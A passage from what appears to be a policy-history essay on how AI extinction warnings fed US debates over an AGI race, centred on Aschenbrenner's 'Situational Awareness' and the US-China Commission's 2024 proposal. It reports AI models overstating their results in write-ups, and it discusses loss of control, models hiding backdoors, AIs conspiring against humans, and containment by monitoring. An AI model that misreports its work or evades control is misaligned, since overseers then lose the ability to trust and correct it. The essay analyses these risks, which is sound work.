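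More than 31,000 people eventually signed. They included the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari (Akhil, 2023, *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*). The letter cites Bostrom's book and asks whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization", but it also raises concerns about propaganda and lost jobs. It describes a race between companies and does not mention China or any advantage a country might gain. As precedents for stopping, the signatories offered human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research on dangerous microbes, and eugenics, but not nuclear weapons.

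The Center for AI Safety, a research and campaign group in San Francisco, published a much shorter warning on 30 May. It read, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared computing's highest prize for their work on neural networks. The heads of three leading AI companies also signed: Altman of OpenAI, Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Other signatories included Bill Gates, the sitting congressman Ted Lieu, and the Chinese scientists Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University.

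The May statement asked for no particular policy. People could sign it whether they wanted a pause, licences or only more research, which helps explain why executives who were building AGI signed it. Readers in government had to decide what treating the risk of extinction as "a global priority" would involve.

### What the nuclear comparison conveys

The May statement cites pandemics and nuclear war as examples of how very large numbers of people could die. Unlike pandemics, nuclear war also reminds people of a technology that gave an advantage to the country that had it first. Nuclear weapons gave the United States four years of military advantage that no other country could match, and they still protect the states that own them. They also came from a secret government program that most Americans remember as a success. An official who hears AI compared to nuclear war learns that AI is dangerous,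 but may also infer that the defence department should handle it, that coming second would be intolerable, and that a large enough program could build it.

The comparison to nuclear weapons can just as easily suggest treaties and inspections. In the newsletter that announced the pause letter, Akhil recalled the Franck Report and the Szilárd petition of 1945, in which Manhattan Project scientists urged the government not to use the bomb on Japanese cities because doing so would start an all-out arms race. Some critics think the analogy is misleading because AI is a general technology with many civilian uses. The EA Forum's reference entry *AI race* gives much the same caution as Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, but about public leaders who describe AI development as winner-take-all. The May statement avoided such language, but a reader who knew the history of the bomb could easily think of AI development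 in those terms anyway.

In July 2023 Alex Karp, the head of the defence software company Palantir, published an essay in the *New York Times* about "our Oppenheimer moment", comparing the choice facing AI engineers with the one that faced the atomic scientists. He granted that the technology might be dangerous but concluded that the United States and its allies should go ahead with AI weapons, because their adversaries would not stop to debate the ethics. His reasoning was much like that of the defence official in the invented example, but he had been selling software to the Pentagon for years and would have wanted the contracts without any warning about AI. His essay shows that talk of atomic danger can be used to argue for racing, but it is poor evidence that such talk changed anybody's mind.

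### The warnings reach Congress

Some of the signatories testified before the Senate. On 16 May Altman told a Judiciary subcommittee that if the technology went wrong it could go "quite wrong", and asked for an agency to license the most capable models. Bengio, Russell and Amodei testified to the same subcommittee on 25 July. Bengio called for research on defences against AI that escapes control, conducted in secure laboratories under multilateral oversight to avoid starting an arms race. Amodei warned that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out biological attacks. He also recommended securing the supply chain for AI hardware to preserve the US lead.

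Russell told the senators that he estimated AGI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion, more than a hundred times the world's annual output. He meant to explain why companies would find it hard to stop. All three witnesses were arguing for regulation, but a senator could also have left the hearing believing that AGI was the most valuable thing anyone could own and that keeping ahead of other countries was part of handling it safely. In the public record of 2023, this hearing comes closest to showing that lawmakers heard the warnings together with the case for competing with other countries, and Amodei presented both.

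Members of Congress also heard about the rivalry from people who said little about catastrophe. That same month Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China's armed forces were spending a far larger share of their budget on AI than America's were, and his case for moving faster did not depend on AGI.

Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, had announced his plan in June. He said that innovation "must be our North Star" and that the United States could not let the Chinese Communist Party write the rules for AI. He thought ordinary hearings were too slow for the subject. He and three other senators, the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, convened nine "AI Insight Forums" between 13 September and 6 December 2023. More than 150 people spoke at them.

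Schumer kept the public and the press out of the sessions. His office published the speakers' written statements, but there is no public transcript, so what is known of the discussion comes from people who attended. Musk, Gates, Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Eric Schmidt attended the first forum, along with union leaders and civil rights advocates. Schumer said afterwards that everyone had raised a hand when he asked whether government should help regulate AI. Musk told reporters that AI was a risk to civilisation. The next six forums covered innovation, jobs, uses of AI in areas such as health and finance, elections, privacy, and copyright.

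### Doomsday and national security on the same day

The eighth forum, "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", took place on 6 December. According to participants, Schumer began by asking each of the 17 speakers for their "p(doom)", the probability that AGI ends in catastrophe, and for a matching "p(hope)". Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute), put his p(doom) in double digits and said any such figure was unacceptably high.

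Bourgon gave the warning in its strongest form in his written statement, telling the senators that AI smarter than people could cause human extinction and that nobody knew how to prevent it. He asked for domestic regulation of the most advanced systems, an international coalition to control them, and government oversight of the hardware needed to train them. His proposals would have restrained American developers as well as foreign ones.

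Other speakers at the session on doomsday disagreed with him about the danger, so the senators did not hear a united scientific warning. Andrew Ng, who had led AI work at Google and the Chinese company Baidu, considered the extinction scenarios far-fetched and urged the senators to regulate harmful applications rather than the underlying technology. Janet Haven, of the research institute Data & Society, wanted policy to begin with the harms AI was already causing.

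The ninth forum, on national security, took place the same day with different speakers. They included Schmidt, Karp, Wang, former defence official Michèle Flournoy and Charles McMillan, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. Much of the discussion was about how quickly the armed forces and intelligence agencies should adopt AI. The dissent came from civil liberties lawyers Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center and Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union. They argued that security agencies already used AI to watch and screen people with too little oversight, and should not be exempt from the rules that applied to other parts of government.

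Bengio, Russell and Bourgon spoke only in the doomsday session. If anyone in the national security session argued that the United States should hurry, none of the three was there to reply that hurrying was the danger. The organisers may have meant nothing by this, since all the forums were arranged by topic, but it left the senators to work out for themselves how competition was connected to the risk of catastrophe.

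### The roadmap of May 2024

The four senators published their conclusions on 15 May 2024 as *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. In the introduction they wrote that "the threat of potential doomsday scenarios" was one of the concerns that had brought them together. But their first recommendations were about funding, and called for federal spending on non-defence AI to reach at least $32 billion a year, the NSCAI's 2021 target, as soon as possible.

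The section that corresponds to the doomsday forum has the milder title "Safeguarding Against AI Risks". The senators encouraged companies to test their systems in detail and not to release any that fell short of industry standards. They asked committees to consider rules based on what a system can do, provided that innovation could continue. They did not recommend the pause of the March letter, the licensing agency that Altman had requested or the international coalition that Bourgon wanted. Testing, which would have required the least of companies, received the most support from the senators of the main proposals in the warnings.

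In the section on national security, the senators acknowledged great uncertainty about whether general-purpose systems would achieve AGI, and noted that experts did not agree on a definition. They asked committees to define AGI better, estimate its likelihood and the size of its risks, and develop a policy based on the answers. The senators gave AGI more attention than the NSCAI had in 2021, but they treated it as a possible danger that Congress did not yet understand, and they did not propose that the United States build it first.

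The roadmap mostly continued earlier policy on China. The senators supported export controls on advanced chips and were interested in security features built into the chips. They wanted to deal with AI's growing demand for electricity partly so that the United States could "remain competitive" with the Chinese Communist Party. They also suggested considering a ban on social scoring and contrasted such a ban with Chinese practice.

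In one recommendation, the senators asked for a way to decide when an AI system would be so powerful that it would pose a grave risk to national security if an adversary acquired it. They said the government should classify any such system, and suggested as a model the Energy Department's handling of Restricted Data, the legal category that protects nuclear weapon designs. The May statement had compared AI with nuclear war to argue that the risks of AI should be a global priority, but the senators used the nuclear comparison to support keeping powerful AI systems secret from rival countries.

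Schumer and his colleagues had heard the extinction warnings directly from some of the world's leading AI scientists, and half a year later they had not called for a race to AGI. This is fairly strong evidence that such warnings are not enough to make politicians want one, although the same senators had also heard Ng and others dismiss the danger. Michael Kuiken, a Schumer aide who helped run the forums, was a member of the Commission when it called for such a race that November.

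## Situational Awareness: the argument and its readers in Washington

On 4 June 2024, three weeks after the four senators published their roadmap, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) argued in *Situational Awareness* that AGI could arrive by 2027 and superintelligence by the end of the decade, that the United States had to get there before China, and that the government would end up in charge of the work. He thought governments had begun to notice AGI in 2023, when it went from a fringe topic to the subject of Senate hearings and world summits, and that a couple more such years would bring in the national security agencies.

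He had started his career in the AI-risk community. Fortune reported in October 2025 that he entered Columbia University at 15, co-founded its effective altruism group and graduated top of his class at 19. He then worked for the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, until the exchange collapsed in November 2022. In 2023 he joined OpenAI's superalignment team, which was researching how people could control AI systems far smarter than themselves.

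OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for leaking internal information. He said he had only shared a safety planning document with three outside researchers, which he called normal practice at the company. He thought OpenAI's real objection was to a memo in which he called its defences against foreign spies badly inadequate. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to the dismissal.

In "Situational Awareness", Aschenbrenner thanks Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and Carl Shulman, a veteran researcher on AI risk, for "formative discussions". This fits Habryka's argument on the EA Forum that the essay would not exist without the community. But he also thanks several researchers at AI companies, where many people already believed that AGI was near.

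### Adding up the orders of magnitude

In his first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner forecasts AI progress by extending two trends. The computing power that companies used to train their best models had been growing roughly threefold a year, and better algorithms had been cutting the computing power needed for a given result at about the same rate. Together, these trends raised what he calls "effective compute" about tenfold a year, which he counts as one order of magnitude.

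Over the four years from 2023 to 2027, these trends give four orders of magnitude, a 10,000-fold increase. Aschenbrenner's best guess was about five, or 100,000-fold, within a range of three to six. He thought computing power was very likely to grow by two orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, which would take a cluster of chips costing tens of billions of dollars, and that growth of three was plausible if somebody spent more than $100 billion. He expected better algorithms to add about two more, for a total of four with the cheaper cluster or five with the more expensive one. His best guess therefore depends on the more expensive cluster, and is ten times what the trends alone would give.

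Aschenbrenner wanted a large figure for future growth in effective compute because he was predicting a repeat of the jump from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023. He estimated that effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude over that period, while the models went from the level of a preschooler to that of a bright high school student. He argued that another jump of that size would take them past people with doctorates. Growth of four orders of magnitude would be slightly smaller than the earlier jump.

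Aschenbrenner also expected gains from "unhobbling", his word for removing obvious limits on what a trained model can do. Getting a model to reason step by step, for example, had improved its results on maths problems more than a tenfold increase in computing power would have. In 2024 a model could usefully produce a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning, about what a person thinks in a few minutes. If it could use millions, it could do the equivalent of months of work. Extrapolating from research on the board game Hex, Aschenbrenner guessed that this might improve a model as much as a further thousandfold increase in training. He expected the result to be an agent that a company could hire like a remote employee.

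This chapter supplies the premise that somebody can build AGI soon. Aschenbrenner used "AGI" to mean a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. This is less demanding than matching people at nearly all cognitive work, which he expected such a system to do soon afterwards.

Aschenbrenner admitted that his forecast had large error bars. Companies were running out of text to train on, and progress could stall if they found no substitute. He also thought such fast growth could not continue past the early 2030s, because nobody could keep multiplying the money spent on chips. AGI might be a long way off if this decade's growth did not produce it.

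### A hundred million researchers

Aschenbrenner opens *From AGI to Superintelligence* with Good's 1965 definition of an ultraintelligent machine. He ends the quotation just before Good's condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. Aschenbrenner leaves the problem of control for another chapter and tries to quantify Good's intelligence explosion in this one.

Aschenbrenner started from the tens of millions of AI chips he expected companies to own by 2027. If a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, those chips could run the equivalent of about 100 million human researchers, and soon run them at ten or more times human speed. A leading laboratory had a few hundred researchers in 2024. He expected a million times more research effort to speed up progress only tenfold. Algorithms would then improve by five orders of magnitude in a year instead of half of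 one, a jump like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 but starting from AGI.

Aschenbrenner thought the most serious obstacle was limited computing power, since researchers need it to test their ideas and a hundred million automated researchers would be sharing the same chips. His friend James Bradbury pointed out that tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning but add little to progress at the leading companies, presumably because they lack chips. Aschenbrenner replied that most academics had been working on other problems and did not know what the companies knew. He added that automated researchers could avoid bugs, choose experiments better and learn a great deal from small ones.

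Aschenbrenner also responded to the economists' objection that ideas get harder to find. Algorithms had become about 100 times more efficient over four years, while the research staff at a leading laboratory had grown perhaps tenfold. He argued that if progress takes so little extra effort, a huge increase in effort should speed it up.

The tenfold speed-up is the most important claim in the chapter, and it is mostly a judgement. Aschenbrenner found it "hard to believe" that so many researchers could not use their chips ten times better, and colleagues told him that avoiding mistakes alone could cut the computing power most projects need by a factor of three to ten. That makes a large speed-up plausible, but a twofold or threefold speed-up would fit much of the same evidence and would give rivals longer to catch up.

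### Decisive advantage, and the Gulf War

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argues that a lead in superintelligence could bring a large military advantage. His main example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and ample time to dig in, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops and tanks. But the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner reasons that if AI scientists could do decades of weapons research in a few years, a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could produce an equally large technological gap. After a very fast intelligence explosion, he adds, even a lead of a few months might be enough.

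Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so this example does not show that the country leading in AI could disarm China or Russia. Aschenbrenner thought such a country could. He suggested that better sensors would find the quietest submarines, that millions of mouse-sized drones could sabotage an enemy's missiles, and that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile.

He did not estimate what these weapons would cost or how well they would have to work. As a recent example of good defence, he cited an Iranian attack on Israel in which the defenders intercepted 99% of 300 missiles. That rate still lets three missiles through, and if they carried nuclear warheads, that prospect could be enough to deter an attack.

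This chapter supplies the premise that AGI gives a decisive advantage, although Aschenbrenner attributes the advantage to superintelligence and relies on an intelligence explosion to get from AGI to superintelligence. *Counter Considerations on AI Arms Races* points out that people who favour racing usually avoid Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage". Aschenbrenner wrote instead of a country having a "decisive economic and military advantage". An official could have taken the idea from the essay without using Bostrom's phrase, so the phrase's absence from a government document is weak evidence that the idea had no influence on it.

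### An assumed Chinese effort

Aschenbrenner argued at length that China could compete. Its factories could already make chips like those in Nvidia's A100, and he thought Huawei's AI chips cost only two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance. China was even better placed on electricity, which he expected to limit the largest clusters more than chips would. In the previous decade, China had added about as much generating capacity as the United States had in total. American companies had better algorithms, but he thought Chinese spies could easily steal them.

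Aschenbrenner wrote that the Chinese Communist Party "probably isn't fully AGI-pilled yet", meaning that it did not yet fully believe in AGI, but he told readers to "operate under the assumption" that a full Chinese effort would come. He was therefore forecasting that China would try to build AGI, and whether it was in fact racing is disputed.

Aschenbrenner expected Beijing to take AGI seriously once it saw AI doing engineers' work, companies worth $10 trillion and clusters costing $1 trillion. Many of those companies and clusters would be American. If he was right about what would alarm China, the American build-out he wanted would help start the Chinese effort he cited as a reason for building.

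Aschenbrenner was more certain that losing the race to China would be terrible. He argued that a dictator with superintelligence could conquer other countries and police his own with millions of obedient robots that would never join a coup. Unlike past dictatorships, this one might never end. He did not claim to know what China's leaders intended, and based his case on the Communist Party's record of famine, repression and surveillance. These fears about China are much older than the warnings about AI, but his argument that defeat could be permanent depends on superintelligence, an idea that came from the people giving those warnings.

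### Loss of control as a reason to lead

Aschenbrenner devotes a chapter, *Superalignment*, to the danger that people will lose control of AI, a subject he knew from his job. Companies shaped their models' behavior by having people rate the models' answers and training the models to earn good ratings. That works only while the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. If a superhuman system wrote a million lines of code in a programming language it had invented, no rater could tell whether the code contained a hidden way in for an attacker.

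A system that learned by trial and error to make money might also learn to lie and commit fraud, since both can be profitable. "Situational Awareness" said that in the worst case, superintelligent systems might "conspire to cut out the humans".

He nevertheless called himself an optimist. He proposed first aligning systems only somewhat smarter than people. AI assistants could help people check such a system's work. Researchers could also study whether a system trained to be honest on easy problems stays honest on hard ones, or look inside it for signs of lying. Once people trusted these systems, they could put millions of them to work on aligning smarter ones. In case that failed, he wanted developers to keep the systems off the internet, monitor them constantly and perhaps withhold knowledge of biology and chemistry from them. He still thought the fast jump to superintelligence could easily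 go wrong, and called the prospect terrifying.

In a footnote to *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner ranked loss of control below his other worries. He was most afraid of new weapons of mass destruction, wars and dangers nobody had thought of, and added that superintelligence might let authoritarians rule "for billions of years". He also wrote in the footnotes that he had "strongly advocated" against a pause in AI development.

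He then used the danger of losing control as an argument for getting ahead. Developers might need to stop for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, or give much of their computing power to safety research. A two-year lead would leave room for either, but a country only two months ahead would keep going for fear of being overtaken. Bostrom had made a similar point in 2017 about developers in general, but Aschenbrenner had in mind an alliance of democracies led by the United States.

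Aschenbrenner thought a treaty could not replace an American lead. If a few months' lead is decisive, each side has an enormous incentive to cheat, and both sides know it. He wanted the United States to offer China a deal only once it was clearly winning. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, while China would agree to safety rules and stay out of the race.

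*Situational Awareness* argues that losing the race is worse than the dangers of hurrying, mainly because a lead would give the leader time to work on safety. This is a better argument than one that ignores those dangers, but it works only if the leader is willing to use that time for safety, and Aschenbrenner doubted that anyone would. He wrote that no laboratory had shown much willingness to make serious sacrifices for safety, and he was not confident that a government project would be competent. The leader may also not know how far ahead it is. If the rival works in secret, a government with a two-year lead may believe it has two months and act accordingly.

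Aschenbrenner reasoned much as the defence official did in the invented example, but in public and with a far better knowledge of the control problem than any official would have. His case shows that someone can understand the warnings in detail, take them seriously and still conclude that his country should try to win. He had generally opposed heavy government involvement in technology, but he said that joining an AI laboratory changed his mind, because he decided that start-ups could not handle superintelligence. This suggests that what he saw at OpenAI influenced him at least as much as the arguments he arrived with.

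### The Project, and what he asked for

*Situational Awareness* predicted that a government AGI program, which it called "The Project", would begin by late 2026, 2027 or 2028. It compared the program's arrival to the spring of 2020, when the American government ignored Covid for weeks, then shut the country down and spent trillions within a month. The essay expected scientists and officials to agree that AGI was close as the models improved, with a frightening demonstration, perhaps of AI breaking into critical systems, removing any remaining doubt.

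The leading laboratories would then merge, more or less voluntarily, perhaps as defence contractors. Congress would pay trillions for chips and power stations, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Superintelligence would follow by 2030.

These are predictions. His recommendations for immediate action were more modest, and most concerned protection against spying. In *Lock Down the Labs*, he urged AI companies to adopt the secrecy of Wall Street trading firms at once, and to vet and monitor the few dozen people who needed to know each important discovery. Later, with the government's help, they should build data centres guarded like military bases. He thought the added security would be worth even a 10% loss of speed.

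In *Parting Thoughts* and elsewhere, Aschenbrenner also called for the largest computing clusters to be built in the United States rather than in Middle Eastern dictatorships, for much more electricity, and for AI companies to work with the armed forces and intelligence agencies. He wanted far more people working on alignment.

*Situational Awareness* presents the government program, which it calls the Project, as something between a prediction and a recommendation. Aschenbrenner called his main claim "not normative, but descriptive", but in the same chapter he called the Project the only sane option and wrote that, if it was inevitable, "earlier seems better". He proposed no bill or budget and left the details of how the Project would work for another day, though an official who believed him would have had no reason to wait.

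### Who read it

The essay reached people far outside the AI world. Within three weeks, Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) had summarized it in ten points, cautioning that it relied on a lot of speculation but calling it a useful guide to what people at the top of Silicon Valley were saying. In September 2024, Ivanka Trump praised it on social media. She held no office, but she had advised her father in the White House, and two months later he won the presidency again. Her praise is some of the firmest evidence of the essay's reach because it is public and attributable, but it doesn't show that she or her father wanted anything done about it.

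The consultancy Gladstone AI had earlier written a report on AI risks for the State Department. Its *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says that people in Silicon Valley had talked about a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years, and that the idea "hit the mainstream" with Aschenbrenner's "influential manifesto". So people who advise the government on AI had read him and thought others had too.

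*Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article published by the Marine Corps University Press, also urges the "Free World" both to win the AGI race and to avoid existential risk. This closely resembles Aschenbrenner's argument, but "free world" is an old Cold War phrase, and a military writer could have used it without reading him.

The main evidence that officials read the essay is an unsourced sentence in Fortune, which reported that policymakers and national security officials passed it around "like the juiciest classified NSA assessment". The magazine did not name the officials or their agencies, or report what any of them did after reading it. It also reported that Aschenbrenner held private discussions with policymakers, again without names. Both reports are believable, given how widely the essay circulated, but they cannot show that it changed anyone's mind or shaped the Commission's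 recommendation that November.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, told Fortune that when he read "Situational Awareness", he expected "some general or national security person" to pick it up and conclude that it required action. Aaronson admired the essay and described well how it might have influenced someone, but he was guessing about a reader he had not met. By 2025, people who wanted to accelerate AI at all costs had become powerful in Washington, and Aaronson worried that they would use the essay whether or not Aschenbrenner agreed with them.

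Some AI safety researchers felt betrayed by Leopold Aschenbrenner. They told Fortune that he had turned their arguments for caution and regulation into a pitch to investors, and a former OpenAI governance researcher said that some of them "basically think he sold out". A former strategist in the effective altruism movement complained that talk of a race to AGI is self-fulfilling. These people spoke anonymously, and some plainly disliked what he had done, but they were well placed to recognise their own ideas.

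Others in the same article traced the essay to the AI companies. A specialist in AI governance described it as common wisdom inside the leading laboratories, written up for outsiders to enjoy. The two accounts are compatible, because many people at those laboratories had first learned about AGI from the AI-risk community.

### Did he describe a race or help to start one?

The most serious political objection comes from securitisation theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and other scholars developed in the 1990s. In their account, securitisation begins when somebody with standing declares that a thing people value, usually the state, faces destruction. Extraordinary measures follow only if the audience agrees. Buzan and Wæver later used "macrosecuritisation" for cases in which the threatened thing is larger than a state, such as humanity.

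The political scientist Nathan Sears used this theory to explain why powerful states so often fail to act against threats to everyone. He argued that when great powers fear each other, claims that the nation is in danger prevail over claims that humanity is, and governments try to acquire the dangerous technology before their rivals do. The failure to put atomic energy under international control in 1946 fits this pattern well.

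Gideon Futerman, a researcher on existential risk, applied Sears's argument to Aschenbrenner's essay in *Against Aschenbrenner*, published on the EA Forum in July 2024. He argued that the essay did more than describe the future, because telling powerful people that a race is inevitable and that their country must win it makes the race more likely and crowds out the idea of a danger that all countries share.

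Aschenbrenner's essay suggests a partial reply. He thought governments would see what AI could do and step in whatever anyone wrote, so someone should prepare them. History gives some support to both men. In 1972, during the Cold War, the superpowers signed a treaty banning biological weapons, so rivalry does not always prevent cooperation. But the Soviet Union then secretly built the world's largest biological weapons program, the kind of cheating Aschenbrenner feared. Futerman's charge also depends on officials having acted on the essay, and there is still little evidence that they did.

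*AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) raises a similar concern without using the theory. It argues that leaders who think a contest for survival will be over in three years can justify almost anything, and cites the red scares and the domino theory that helped lead the United States into Vietnam. If AGI were a decade further off, it argues, there would be time to improve safety methods and build trust between governments. This argument is about urgency, so it applies even to a reader who agrees with Aschenbrenner about everything except the date.

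Critics also point to Aschenbrenner's financial interest. He launched a hedge fund, Situational Awareness LP, at the same time as the essay, and hired Shulman as its research director. Fortune reported that the fund managed more than $1.5 billion by late 2025 and had returned 47% after fees in the first half of that year. It bought shares in chipmakers, power companies and others that would profit from an AI boom. These companies would also supply a government project, so Aschenbrenner stood to gain if either investors or officials believed him.

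Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher and friend of Aschenbrenner, saw the fund as a sign of sincerity because Aschenbrenner was betting on his beliefs. A spokesperson said Aschenbrenner had put almost all his own wealth into it. He had also presented some of the essay's themes at an OpenAI staff meeting before he left the company, so he did not invent them to attract investors. The fund is a good reason to check his numbers, particularly his dates, but it does not make them wrong.

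### The forecasts in December 2026

Kannegieter thought AGI by 2027 was too optimistic. He argued that language models matched patterns and could not reason, citing a set of abstract puzzles on which the best model scored 43% and people averaged 84%. High-quality training data might run out by 2028. He also doubted that anyone would soon stop models from making things up, and such errors would ruin research that built on its own earlier results.

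His claim about reasoning has turned out to be wrong. Live Science reported that in September 2026 about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, in 88 hours. Aschenbrenner had predicted that AI would beat people with doctorates at raw problem-solving by 2025 or 2026, and it has. The gains came largely from longer reasoning, which he had listed under "unhobbling".

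Kannegieter was closer to the truth about reliability. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI asked two leading models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. Their methods achieved 15% and 2% of the human method's gain, and their write-ups overstated the results.

Research automation has so far roughly followed Aschenbrenner's timetable. In the slower of his two versions, AI engineers would make work 1.5 to 2 times faster in 2026 or 2027. The evaluator METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR's figure measures something different from his, but it also suggests a speedup. He expected AI to do more than 90% of the research in 2027 or 2028. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of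 the company's research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

He also expected frightening demonstrations around this time, and named autonomous hacking as a likely one. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet.

His optimism about alignment has held up less well. He wrote that deep learning often generalises in harmless ways, so a model tends to learn what its trainers meant. In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". The team also found it very difficult to explain fully how a model works, which he had expected.

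Aschenbrenner forecast that American laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. This is almost impossible to check because a successful theft would probably stay secret. The best Chinese models are now some months behind the American ones, while he thought American companies could be years ahead if they kept their secrets. Theft could explain this small gap, but so could published research and Chinese researchers' own work.

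Aschenbrenner has been least accurate about politics. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his dated forecasts, finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on what governments would do, and notes that Washington loosened export controls where he had expected it to tighten security. The laboratories he thought would merge are still competing, and Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. His forecast gives the Project until 2028 to begin.

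## The US-China Commission's 2024 proposal for an AGI Manhattan Project

On 19 November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner predicted that the American government would end up running an AGI project, the US-China Commission published its annual report. The first of the report's 32 recommendations was that Congress start a crash program to acquire AGI. If catastrophic-risk framing helped persuade the American government to race, its influence should be easiest to find in this proposal.

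### What the Commission can do

Congress created the Commission in October 2000, the same month President Clinton signed a law preparing the way for permanent normal trade with China. According to the Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), its job is to "monitor, investigate, and report to Congress" on what the economic relationship with China means for national security. Party leaders in the House and Senate appoint its 12 members. They can hold hearings, receive classified briefings and make recommendations, which Congress may ignore, but they cannot start or fund a program.

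A Reuters story carried by ThePrint described the Commission as known for hawkish proposals. Most of its ten top recommendations in 2024 fit that description. The Commission urged Congress to end the duty exemption for parcels worth less than $800, restrict or ban Chinese humanoid robots, and repeal China's normal trade status, which Clinton's law had made possible. Only the recommendations on AGI and biotechnology called for government investment in new technology at home.

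The Commission would probably have called for a tougher technology policy in 2024 regardless of what anyone had written about extinction, but its members' choice of AGI is harder to explain.

### The program they asked for

The commissioners urged Congress to create and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" that would race to acquire AGI. They defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task".

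This definition sets two different targets. The first is a system that equals people at all cognitive work, and the second is one that beats the best living expert at everything, which many people would call superintelligence. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, noticed the problem on the day of publication and thought it unclear what achieving the goal would mean. Officials paying contractors would need a clear target to judge when the work was finished. The difference between the targets also matters for safety, because people would find it much harder to check the work of a system better than all of them.

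The first of the commissioners' two specific requests was for "broad multiyear contracting authority", and the funding to go with it, so that the government could hire AI, cloud and data centre companies. Congress usually provides money a year at a time, so a company that builds a data centre for the government could lose its customer at the next budget. A multiyear contract reduces that risk.

The other was a DX rating for "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". Under a 1950 law, the Defense Department can require American suppliers to fill its priority orders before commercial ones. Most of those orders have a lower rating, DO, and DX orders go ahead of them too. If a hospital, an army base and the AGI program all ordered the large transformers that data centres need from the same factory, a DX rating would put the AGI program first, the army base second and the hospital last.

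A DX rating would have helped more with transformers and generators than with chips, because an American priority order has no legal force in Taiwan. According to the report's technology chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a single Taiwanese company makes almost all of the advanced chips that Nvidia and AMD design.

The commissioners left everything else to the executive branch, naming no agency, budget or deadline. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner and former Senate aide who had helped run Schumer's forums, told Axios in February 2025 that the program would have to work through contracts with AI companies. He compared it to Apollo and the original Manhattan Project, which had also relied on industry. The chemical company DuPont, for example, built and ran the wartime plutonium plant in Washington State. But the government owned both the plant and the plutonium,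 whereas the Commission did not specify who would own the AGI.

The AGI recommendation also has no provision for secrecy or security, although protection against Chinese spies was what Aschenbrenner had wanted most urgently. A program that followed the recommendation exactly could have paid companies to develop AGI in the same poorly guarded laboratories he had complained about.

### What the report leaves out

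Lovely found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the 793-page report, all in passages recommending the Manhattan Project-style program.

The Commission wrote in its technology chapter that whichever country leads in key technologies "will tip the balance of power in its favor". It cited an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that AI could add up to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy, or about 4% of world output. Stuart Russell had told senators the year before that AGI would be worth thousands of times more. The Commission described AI there as a valuable technology with military uses, much as the NSCAI had in 2021, and did not argue that its owner could disarm every rival.

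They gave no date for AGI and no reason to expect it soon.

The commission wrote a great deal about China, but mostly about chips, data and industrial policy. China's government had put more than $150 billion into semiconductors since 2014. It had also run crash programs, including Project 596, which produced the country's first atomic bomb in 1964. These examples could suggest that Beijing knows how to organise a Manhattan Project, but the commission presented no evidence that it had organised one for AGI.

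Overall, the chapter concluded that China was having "mixed success" in AI. The United States led in advanced chips, computing power and models, and Chinese companies were about five years behind the leaders in mass-producing the best logic chips. These findings don't rule out a Chinese sprint to AGI, since a country that is behind may try harder. But the case for urgency had to rest on something other than the report's findings.

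The recommendation does not address how to keep AGI under control. The Washington Times (2024) quoted its definition as saying AGI would "usurp" the sharpest human minds, which at least suggests machines taking over. The version on the Commission's website has "surpass", as does Lovely's quotation. In neither version did the commissioners develop the idea of a takeover. The four senators' roadmap of May 2024 had asked Congress to estimate AGI's likelihood and dangers before deciding on a policy, but six months later the Commission proposed a policy without those estimates.

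### Kuiken's account

The best evidence of how the recommendation came about is Kuiken's remark in the Axios interview about what he had told his fellow commissioners "when I put this idea on the table". So he was at least one of the proposal's sponsors. He was an unusual one because he had helped run the Senate forums, and few people in Washington had been better placed to hear the extinction warnings.

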